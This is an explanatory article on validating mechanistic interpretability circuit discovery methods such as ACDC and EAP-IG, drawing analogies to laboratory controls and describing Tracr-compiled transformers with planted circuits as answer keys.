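# Testing circuit discovery methods with planted circuits and experimental controls

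## Circuits and the methods that search for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and can read all its numerical weights, but training sets those weights, and nobody writes down the procedure they implement. In circuit discovery, researchers look for a small part of the network, a *circuit*, that produces one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. They first did this by hand, but since 2023 they have had algorithms that take a network and a task and return a circuit. One way to check whether these algorithms return the right circuit is to run them on networks in which an experimenter has planted a known circuit, and on networks that should contain no circuit.

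### Drawing a transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a *residual stream*. At each token position, the stream is a vector that starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. The stream only stores this running sum, which later layers take as input.

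The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight and copies information to the current position, mainly from the positions with large weights. The head is said to "attend" to those positions. An MLP layer is a small conventional network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

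Because the stream is a sum, researchers can separate its terms. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer run independently and that every component reads from and writes to the stream by linear maps. Layer 2's contribution to the input of layer 9 is therefore a definite quantity, even with six layers in between. This lets researchers draw the model as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat the attention heads and MLP layers as *nodes* and draw an *edge* from one node to another wherever the first node's output is part of the second node's input. In a modern transformer, every node has an edge to every node downstream of it.

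The graph is large even for small models. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, and its graph has 32,491 edges. The count is so high because each head has three inputs: the query and the key, which together set its attention weights, and the value, which supplies what it copies. A single head in the last layer can receive signals from 144 earlier nodes through each input, for a total of 432 edges. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Finer graphs can have a node for each neuron or each token position.

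A circuit is a subgraph of the model whose nodes and edges connect the input to the logits and together produce a given behaviour. Researchers usually want the smallest such subgraph, because the whole model trivially reproduces its own behaviour.

### The running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the best-known circuit by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A model can do this by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model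 gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They worked backwards from the logits and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of the classes correspond roughly to the steps of the procedure. *Duplicate token heads* are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the next class's attention to "John". *Name mover heads* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Other classes supply the duplicate signal by another route. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the correct answer's logit, and eight *backup name mover heads* take over the copying if an experimenter disables the regular ones.

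### Ablation and faithfulness

To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep it running and *ablate* everything else, which means replacing the signals outside it with something uninformative. Three kinds of replacement are common.

*Zero ablation* sets the signal to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it and suggest that later nodes may rely on a component's average output as a constant, which zeroing also removes. *Mean ablation* substitutes the component's average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies between those prompts, such as which name a head has copied, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that the head has copied a name. *Resampling ablation* substitutes the component's value on another input. For IOI, this is usually a corrupted version of the original sentence. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such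 as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) prefers resampling, following an argument that zeros and means push the network into states it would never reach on real text.

Resampling is the same operation as an *interchange intervention*, which *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) defines. The experimenter runs the model on a base input but gives a chosen internal variable the value it has on a source input, then looks at the output. For example, the base could be the John sentence, the source the Sally sentence and the variable the output of a duplicate token head. If that output encodes the repetition, the intervention should remove this information and weaken the preference for "Mary".

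On edges the operation is more selective, since a node's output can reach one destination intact and another in corrupted form. Write $z_u$ for the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ for its output on the corrupted input, and let $i_{uv}$ be 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Hanna and colleagues then set the input of node $v$ to

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right].$$

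This is equivalent to running the ordinary model on the clean sentence if the circuit includes every edge, and on the corrupted sentence if it includes none.

*Faithfulness* is how closely the output of this hybrid matches the output of the full model. One way to measure it is with the task's own metric. Wang and colleagues found that their IOI circuit, with mean ablation outside it, had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which is 87% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues rescale the metric as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted inputs. A circuit gets 0 if it matches the full model's score on corrupted inputs and 1 if it matches the score on clean inputs.

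The other common measure compares whole probability distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_{y} p_M(y)\, \log \frac{p_M(y)}{p_C(y)},$$

where $p_M(y)$ and $p_C(y)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next token $y$. Researchers average this over the prompts. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the model favours. Some put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* The KL form needs no list of right and wrong answers. It also registers changes that a logit difference misses: a circuit could preserve the gap between "Mary" and "John" exactly while making some unrelated word the likeliest continuation.

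Recent papers use both forms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures KL divergence at the last position of the prompt. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the rescaled logit difference and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% for each of four models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

### Four ways to search

A graph with 32,491 edges has $2^{32{,}491}$ subgraphs, which is too many to try them all. The methods that the later experiments test differ mainly in how they avoid trying every subgraph.

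**ACDC** (Automatic Circuit Discovery), from Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, testing each node's incoming edges one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with its corrupted value, runs the model, and permanently removes the edge if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ. The remaining edges form the circuit. This requires a run of the model for each candidate edge, and because the procedure is greedy, the order in which it visits edges can change the result. The result also depends a good deal on the threshold. On IOI with τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the circuit published by Wang and colleagues. With τ near 0.004, it kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with several heads that are not in the published circuit. The experiment can't determine whether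 those extra heads are ACDC's mistakes or Wang and colleagues' omissions.

**Subnetwork probing (SP)** learns which components to keep. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced it in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* to test whether the language model BERT encodes properties such as parts of speech. They gave each weight, or group of weights, a mask value between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and adjusted the masks by gradient descent. The objective combined the task error with a penalty, of strength λ, on the share of masks that stay on. Because on-or-off choices have no gradient, they sampled each mask during training from a smooth distribution that still gives nonzero probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits. They replaced the task error with KL divergence from the full model, and they used the masks to interpolate between a component's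 clean and corrupted outputs instead of scaling weights towards zero. After training, they round every mask to 0 or 1. Node SP puts masks on nodes, and edge SP puts them on edges. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of corrupting each edge without actually doing it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use a first-order Taylor approximation: the change in a signal, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that signal. For the edge from $u$ to $v$, in the notation above, the score is

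$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{v} L,$$

where $L$ is the loss (for IOI, minus the logit difference) and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. Since that input is a plain sum, one gradient serves every edge arriving there. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore score the whole graph, and the circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. The approximation can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the measured effects of patching and found only a weak correlation ($R^2$ = 0.27). EAP also fails outright if the loss is KL divergence, because the unmodified model has zero divergence from itself, that is the minimum, and at a minimum every gradient vanishes.

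**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)**, from Hanna and colleagues, goes after this problem of flat gradients. A signal can matter a great deal and still have a slope of zero at the clean input, much as a hilltop is level at the very top. EAP-IG therefore takes the gradient at several points on the straight line between the corrupted input and the clean one, and averages:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

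Here $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. With $m = 1$ the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough. KL divergence works as a loss at the blended inputs. The gain over EAP varies by task. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), EAP's circuits were useless below 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG scored highly. On IOI with the logit-difference loss, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by patching each edge passed 0.8. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC on Llama,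 Gemma and Qwen models, and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

### Why a faithful circuit may still be the wrong one

All four methods search for components whose corruption changes the model's output. Researchers then score the resulting circuit by corrupting everything else and checking whether the output changes. A high score shows that the search did well at roughly what it optimises, but it is much weaker evidence that the circuit is the mechanism the model uses on ordinary text.

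Wang and colleagues give a simple example of a circuit that is faithful but incomplete. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and produces the answer if either one fires. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. ACDC would return only one of them, with a perfect faithfulness score. It would remove the first circuit's edges because cutting them doesn't change the output, then keep the second circuit's edges because the output now depends on them.

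Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They also built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, at least as close as the 26-head circuit's, although it left out heads that their other experiments had shown to affect the answer. Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness. Geng and colleagues report that the faithfulness score can even rank two circuits of the same size in the wrong order.

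A better score would help, but someone would have to show that it was better. Gupta and colleagues note that validating a procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it separates true circuits from false ones, and nobody has the true circuits for the models that people care about. As a substitute, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against circuits that researchers had found by hand, but they warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. Testing whether a discovery method finds real mechanisms therefore requires a network whose mechanism is known before the search begins.

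## What laboratory controls test

Chemists and biologists have the same problem with their instruments. A laboratory that measures a pollutant in river water doesn't know the true amount, so it can't judge from the result alone whether the method worked. It also runs the method on samples whose contents it knows. A *positive control* contains the substance the method is meant to find, and a *negative control* lacks it. If the method misses the substance in a positive control, it could miss it in a real sample too. If it reports the substance in a negative control, its positive results on real samples are suspect.

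Many laboratory tests include both positive and negative controls. Ren, Shi and Zheng (2024), in *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling*, describe a protein test from the company Olink, in which two DNA-tagged probes bind to the same protein and their tags join into a strand that a machine can count. The laboratory adds non-human proteins and their matching antibodies to every sample. If these give no signal, the test has failed, and a low reading for a human protein is not evidence that the sample contains little of it. Each plate also has three wells that contain only buffer. The laboratory uses the background signal from these wells to calculate the smallest amount of protein the test can detect.

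### Spike-ins and recovery

A method can pass a positive control in clean buffer and still fail in blood or sludge. To check for this, laboratories use a *spike-in*, a known amount of a known substance added to a real sample. They measure one portion of the sample as it is and another portion with the spike. If $x_u$ is the amount found in the unspiked portion, $x_s$ the amount found in the spiked portion and $k$ the amount added, the US Environmental Protection Agency computes percent recovery, in EPA's *Equations Utilized in Conjunction with SOM02.2* (2014), as

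$$R = 100 \times \frac{x_s - x_u}{k}.$$

*Alternative Approaches to Collecting and Interpreting Matrix Spike Data* (McCarty, Walters and Schofield, 2008) reports a test for 2-methylnaphthalene, an organic pollutant, in sewage sludge. The laboratory measured 29 micrograms per kilogram in the unspiked sludge, added 489, and then measured 479. It therefore recovered (479 − 29)/489, or 92%, of what it added.

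The subtraction removes whatever was already in the sample, but it works badly when that background is large. For another pollutant, a phthalate, the unspiked sludge measured 170,000 micrograms per kilogram and the spiked sludge 140,000, after a spike of 419. The formula gives a physically impossible recovery of −7,160%. Sludge is uneven, and the two portions differed by far more than the spike added.

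McCarty and colleagues suggest dividing by the expected total instead, $x_s/(x_u + k)$, which gives 82% here and can never be negative. But when the background is large, this version hardly depends on the spike. A method that missed the 419 micrograms and measured 170,000 both times would score 99.8%. Their other suggestion, to measure the unspiked sample first and then choose a spike large enough to stand out, is better. Likewise, if a network already performs the task in some other way, it is better to measure that first and then plant a mechanism with an effect large enough to stand out.

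### The ERCC spike-ins

The best-studied spike-ins are for RNA sequencing, which measures how active genes are by counting the RNA copies that cells make of them. A machine reads short fragments of the RNA, and software assigns each read to a gene. The External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) designed a set of 92 artificial RNAs that laboratories add to a sample before preparing it for sequencing. Like natural messenger RNA, they have a tail of repeated A's and are roughly 250 to 2,000 letters long. *The impact of amplification on differential expression analyses by RNA-seq* reports that their concentrations range from 0.01 to 30,000 attomoles per microlitre, or about 6,000 to 18 billion molecules per microlitre.

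The sequences match almost nothing in the human genome, so the unspiked amount is effectively zero and recovery is the amount found divided by the amount added. In practice, researchers compare the number of reads for each RNA with the number expected from its concentration.

The set can also provide positive and negative controls in the same experiment. *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples* (Risso, Ngai and colleagues, 2014) describes two mixes of the RNAs. The ratio of concentrations between Mix 1 and Mix 2 is 4:1 for 23 of the RNAs, 2:3 for another 23, 1:2 for another 23 and 1:1 for the last 23. If a laboratory adds Mix 1 to one sample and Mix 2 to another, an analysis comparing the samples should find differences of the right sizes for 69 of the RNAs and no difference for the other 23.

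The range of concentrations shows how detection depends on the amount present, and it helps separate chance misses from systematic ones, which a single control at one concentration couldn't do. *Synthetic spike-in standards for RNA-seq experiments* (2011) tested an earlier version of the set, with 96 RNAs, and found that read counts rose in proportion to the input over six orders of magnitude. Six RNAs went undetected in a library made only of spike-ins. Five of them were among the rarest, at 0.6 to 2.5 molecules in every 10 million, so the sequencer could easily have missed them by chance. The sixth was common enough to have a more than 99% chance of being detected. It was unusually short and probably folded on itself, and a preparation step that sorts molecules by size may have discarded it.

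The study also used the spike-ins to measure false positives. About 0.7% of the fragments mapped to the wrong strand of a spike-in, where there was no RNA. A researcher therefore needs to find clearly more than 0.7% of a gene's fragments on the opposite strand to conclude that the gene produces RNA from that strand.

### When the control is unlike the real thing

Spike-ins can mislead if the rest of the sample interferes with the measurement or if the added material behaves differently from the natural kind. In *Performance assessment of total RNA sequencing of human biofluids and extracellular vesicles*, measured amounts of the ERCC RNAs agreed well with expected amounts in every fluid except conditioned medium, the liquid in which cells have been growing. That fluid also had the most RNA of its own, which leaves fewer reads for the spike-ins.

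*CapTrap-seq* gives a clear example of a control that differs from the natural material it represents. Its method captures RNA molecules by a chemical cap at one end, which natural messenger RNAs have and the ERCC spike-ins lack. Uncapped spike-ins would make the method appear to miss RNA that it can detect, so the researchers had to add caps to the spike-ins with enzymes first.

The general term for what uncapped spike-ins lack here is *commutability*. A control is commutable if it responds to a test method as real samples do. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that this is always relative to a pair of measurement procedures, because the formal definition compares two relations: how the results of the two procedures relate on the control, and how they relate on real samples. To test it, a laboratory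 measures both kinds of material with both procedures. Let $B_{\text{control}}$ and $B_{\text{real}}$ be the average differences between the procedures on each. The control passes if

$$|B_{\text{control}} - B_{\text{real}}| + U < M,$$

where $U$ is the uncertainty of the comparison and $M$ is a margin fixed in advance.

Controls can fail this test badly. Hospitals measure troponin, a heart protein, to diagnose heart attacks, and quality-assessment programmes send them control samples to check their machines. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* found that one programme's materials were non-commutable for every troponin test it compared, with biases from −83% to 944%. Pooled human serum was commutable for all of them. Results can also be inconclusive, as most were when Linsinger and colleagues compared reference materials for metals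 in blood with 42 blood samples.

The main dispute about the ERCC RNAs concerns *normalization*, the adjustment that makes read counts comparable between samples. If every sample gets the same amount of spike-in, each can be rescaled until the spike-in counts match, but this works only if laboratory handling affects the spike-ins and the natural genes in the same way. Risso and colleagues checked this on two data sets and found that it didn't. In a comparison of two standard human RNA samples, the spike-ins consistently made up a larger share of the reads in one than in the other. In zebrafish cells, their share was higher in treated fish than in untreated ones. When Risso and colleagues compared two untreated samples, which should have been alike, rescaling by the spike-ins made genes in general look more active in one of them. A more flexible statistical method, which estimates a separate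 effect of handling on each gene, gave reasonable results with the same spike-ins.

Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing*, reached a more favourable conclusion for experiments on single cells. They added the ERCC set and a second synthetic set to wells that each held one mouse cell, either separately or already mixed. The ratio of the two sets varied only slightly more when they were added separately, which suggests that uneven pipetting was not a serious problem. Differences in how the two sets behaved caused an error of at most about 8% in the scaling factors, while the cells themselves needed corrections of at least 30%. Ding, Zheng and Wang (2017), in *Assessment of Single Cell RNA-Seq Normalization Methods*, also found that methods using the ERCC RNAs did better than methods without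 them on data from diluted RNA.

Lun and colleagues suggest that Risso's samples, which contained many cells, made it harder to decide how much spike-in to add. They may be right, but their experiment compared two synthetic sets, and they expect a larger difference between synthetic and natural RNA. They also point out that a constant difference cancels out when comparing cells, though it matters a great deal when measuring absolute amounts. Similarly, if planted circuits were easier to find than natural ones by the same amount for every discovery method, tests on them would still rank the methods correctly but would overstate their accuracy on natural circuits.

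### Estimating false discoveries with decoys

A negative control shows that a method can produce false results, but researchers often want to know how many of the results on a real sample are false. Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, has a way to estimate this. A mass spectrometer measures the masses of protein fragments, and software searches a database of known sequences for the best match to each measurement. The software nearly always finds one, even if the right sequence isn't in the database.

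In *Target-Decoy Search Strategy for Increased Confidence in Large-Scale Protein Identifications by Mass Spectrometry*, Elias and Gygi (2007) describe adding an equal number of false sequences, or *decoys*, such as the real ones written backwards. Every match to a decoy is wrong. If wrong matches fall on real and decoy sequences equally often, the number of decoy matches also estimates the number of wrong matches among the real sequences. The *false discovery rate*, the share of reported matches that are wrong, is then roughly

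$$\text{FDR} \approx \frac{\text{decoy matches}}{\text{target matches}},$$

where the targets are the real sequences.

Suppose 5,000 target matches and 250 decoy matches score above a threshold. The estimated false discovery rate is 250/5,000, or 5%. A stricter threshold might leave 4,000 target matches and 40 decoy matches, which lowers the estimated rate to 1%. This would remove about 210 wrong matches, but also about 790 correct ones.

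The estimate is accurate only if the decoys attract as many errors as the real sequences do. If a sample contains a slight variant of a known protein, the software may wrongly match it to the known version but will hardly ever match it to a reversed sequence. The estimated error rate is then too low. In a network with a planted circuit, the edges outside the circuit can serve as decoys, but edges that carry no signal are easy to reject, so they can also make the estimate too low.

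### The dead salmon

A well-known negative control in neuroscience used a dead salmon. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Bennett and colleagues compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 counted as active, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

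With that many tests, noise alone should produce about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like active brain regions. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, each voxel must pass a threshold of about 6 in a million. Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections, and no voxels remained significant, even when they relaxed the corrected threshold to 25%.

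The experiment showed that an analysis without correction could find brain activity where there was none. It didn't show that brain scanning fails in general or that any particular result in living people was false. Correction can also hide real but weak effects. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the standard threshold left one active region on the right side of the brain. Displaying the weaker results as well revealed much more symmetrical activity.

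Circuit discovery also tests many candidates. A rule that accepted one in a thousand irrelevant edges would return about 32 false edges from the graph of GPT-2 small. But correcting for the number of tests may not be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that an effect can be large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

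Testing a method on a dead salmon can expose false positives, but it can't show whether the method explains a working system correctly. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose whole design is known. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the data with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

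One experiment, which closely resembles ablation in a neural network, disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and a few of these stopped only one game. The transistors form general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, and the games differ in how they use them. A neuroscientist with similar data from a brain might wrongly conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

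Other methods gave similarly mixed results. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method that looks for patterns shared across many transistors picked out the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory, but this falls well short of explaining how the processor works. Jonas and Kording propose testing such methods on systems like this one before trusting them to explain brains.

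Commutability is again a concern. A brain is noisier than a chip, has more redundancy, and wasn't designed, so a method could fail on the chip for reasons that don't apply to brains. The false "Donkey Kong transistors" still matter for circuit discovery. The measurements were correct, since the game didn't start without those transistors. The mistake was to infer that a part is the mechanism for a behaviour because the behaviour depends on it, and this mistake was visible only because the chip's design was known.

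Each of these controls has a counterpart in circuit discovery:

| Laboratory control | Counterpart in circuit discovery | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | A network with a planted circuit, such as a program compiled into a transformer | Does the method find what is there? |
| Negative control, such as buffer or a dead salmon | A network with random weights | Does the method report what is not there? |
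| Spike-ins at a range of concentrations | Planted circuits of different sizes and strengths | How does recovery change with the size or strength of the plant? |
| Decoy sequences | Edges known to lie outside the planted circuit | What share of the reported edges is false? |
| Commutability test | The same methods run on planted circuits and on circuits in pretrained models | Do results on planted circuits carry over? |
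| Microprocessor with a known design | A network whose whole computation is known | Does the method lead to the right explanation? |

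## Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct way to get a network with a known circuit is to set the weights by hand instead of training it. This is slow for all but the smallest networks, so researchers write a short program and use a compiler to turn it into weights. Most of the tests that follow use Tracr, which compiles programs written in a language called RASP.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which is designed so that a programmer can write only what a transformer could compute. Every variable is a sequence with one value for each input token. A program starts with `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0.

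An *element-wise* operation computes a new value at each position from the values already at that position. For example, `tokens == "x"` is true wherever the token is "x". Element-wise operations match MLP layers, which also work on each position separately.

To move information between positions, a program has to use `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares every pair of positions and returns a true/false grid, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each position it could receive from. `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the selected columns of each row. If the sequence is 10, 20, 30, a row that selects the first two columns gives 15, and a row that selects none gives 0. Together the two operations match an attention head, with the grid as its attention pattern and the average as what it copies. A related operation, `selector_width`, counts the selected columns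 in each row. If every position selects all positions with the same token as its own, the widths for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues used RASP programs to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, but they still got the weights by training. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer trained on both the correct outputs and the program's attention patterns reached 99.9% accuracy.

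### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, removed the training step. Their main example is `frac_prevs`, which gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, which gives the fraction of them that contain "x".

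Tracr first traces the program into a graph that runs from `tokens` and `indices` to the output, with a node for each operation in between. It then lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed in advance.

Next, Tracr assigns each variable its own directions in the residual stream. A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value, with a 1 along the direction of its current value and 0 along the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and the coordinate along it equals the variable's value. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and Tracr reserves them from the first layer to the last, even for a variable that only one layer uses. The compiled `frac_prevs` model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1,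 and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

Tracr builds a component for each operation separately. An element-wise operation becomes an MLP, which works as a lookup table if its inputs and outputs are categorical. For numerical inputs, the first layer of the MLP sorts the input into narrow bins and the second maps each bin to its output. A `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head. The head's query and key weights produce the attention pattern, and its value and output weights copy the averaged variable into the directions reserved for the result.

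The attention weights in a row always add up to 1, whereas a row in RASP can be empty. Tracr therefore puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every input, for heads to attend to when there is nothing else. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = 100\left(s_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, b_j\right),$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the program selects $j$ for $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_j$ is 1 for the beginning-of-sequence token and 0 for any other. The attention weight is proportional to $e^{a_{ij}}$. A selected token scores 100, the beginning-of-sequence token 50 and the rest 0. The selected tokens share the attention equally, and the beginning-of-sequence token gets about $10^{-22}$ times as much as any of them. If the program selects nothing, the beginning-of-sequence token gets practically all of it.

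For `selector_width`, Tracr changes the ½ to 1, so that the beginning-of-sequence token always gets as much attention as each selected token. The head copies a 1 from the beginning-of-sequence token and a 0 from the rest. With $w$ selected tokens, the head outputs $1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP computes $w$ from this value.

Finally, Tracr assigns the components to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, and each component has to come after everything it depends on. Tracr places each component according to the longest chain of operations leading to it, then merges layers whose components can run in parallel. The result is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary. If a layer has no operation to perform, Tracr fills it with a component that writes nothing. The finished weights go into a standard transformer without layer normalization, a rescaling step that most language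 models apply before each layer.

### The answer key for `frac_prevs`

The program needs an MLP followed by an attention head. Since Tracr's models start with attention and end with an MLP, the compiled model has four components, and the first and last are idle. MLP 1 computes `is_x` and attention head 2 computes `frac_prevs`. No component computes `prevs` by itself, because the selector is the attention pattern of head 2. On the input "x a c x", the model works as follows:

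| Position | Token | `is_x`, from MLP 1 | Positions that head 2 averages | `frac_prevs`, from head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

The construction also determines which edges carry these signals. If the embedded input is one node and each head has separate query, key and value inputs, as in the graph of GPT-2 small, the circuit has five edges:

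| Edge | Signal that the circuit uses |
|---|---|
| Input → MLP 1 | The token at each position |
| Input → query of head 2 | The position of the receiving token |
| Input → key of head 2 | The positions of the tokens it could select |
| MLP 1 → value of head 2 | `is_x` |
| Head 2 → output | `frac_prevs` |

The full graph has 23 edges, so a discovery method should return these five and reject the other 18. These counts depend on how finely one draws the graph. Gupta and colleagues merge the three inputs of each head when they score circuits, which would leave four true edges out of 15.

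Even when the true circuit is known exactly, a method can miss one of its edges for reasons that have little to do with how it searches. The query and key edges in this model carry positions, which are the same in every prompt of the same length. Resampling either edge from another such prompt therefore changes neither the head's input nor the output. A search based on resampling can't detect these edges, although the program depends on them. Zero ablation would reveal them, since a head without position information attends to all tokens equally.

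### TracrBench and other compiled models

Each program tests a method on only one circuit, and RASP programs are hard to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to generate many of them with language models. They chose 121 simple algorithms, such as replacing each element with the parity of its position, and prompted a version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each. The prompt described RASP and included parts of its source code. Only 49 of the programs were correct, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand.

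A program had to pass five checks. It had to run without errors and agree with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 test inputs. It then had to pass Tracr's validator, which catches some programs that don't convert into equivalent weights, and compile without errors. Finally, the compiled transformer had to give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. Thurnherr and Scheurer also checked the generated programs by hand. These checks establish that a model computes the right function. We know it does so by the intended mechanism because of how Tracr builds it.

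Most of the programs are short, with around six calls to RASP functions, but the longest has 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters. In a later test, Thurnherr and Scheurer used 20 of the programs as examples in the prompt and gave GPT-4 Turbo five attempts at each of the other 101. It solved 57 in RASP, mostly easy ones, and 96% of the same tasks in Python. They attributed the gap to the scarcity of RASP in the training data and expected it to shrink as models improved. Other researchers had already generated large numbers of programs by combining a few basic operations at random. According to Thurnherr and Scheurer, the resulting models are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms.

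Researchers still use compiled RASP programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles them with Tracr's procedure, and *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr for a more demanding control. It compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One applies a single joint rule, and the other checks separately whether the previous token is "a" and the current one is "b". The two models agree at every position on all 30 sequences of one to four letters made from "a" and "b". A method that recovers mechanisms should still distinguish them, which is impossible from their outputs alone.

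*ALTA* (2024) is an alternative to Tracr with a different language and compiler. Its transformers can use the same weights in every layer and run for more layers on some inputs than on others, which allows loops that RASP can't express. However, ALTA has limited support for arithmetic and, like RASP, can't describe a model that outputs probabilities. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), an AI agent starts from an explanation, writes the weights directly without a compiler, and tests them.

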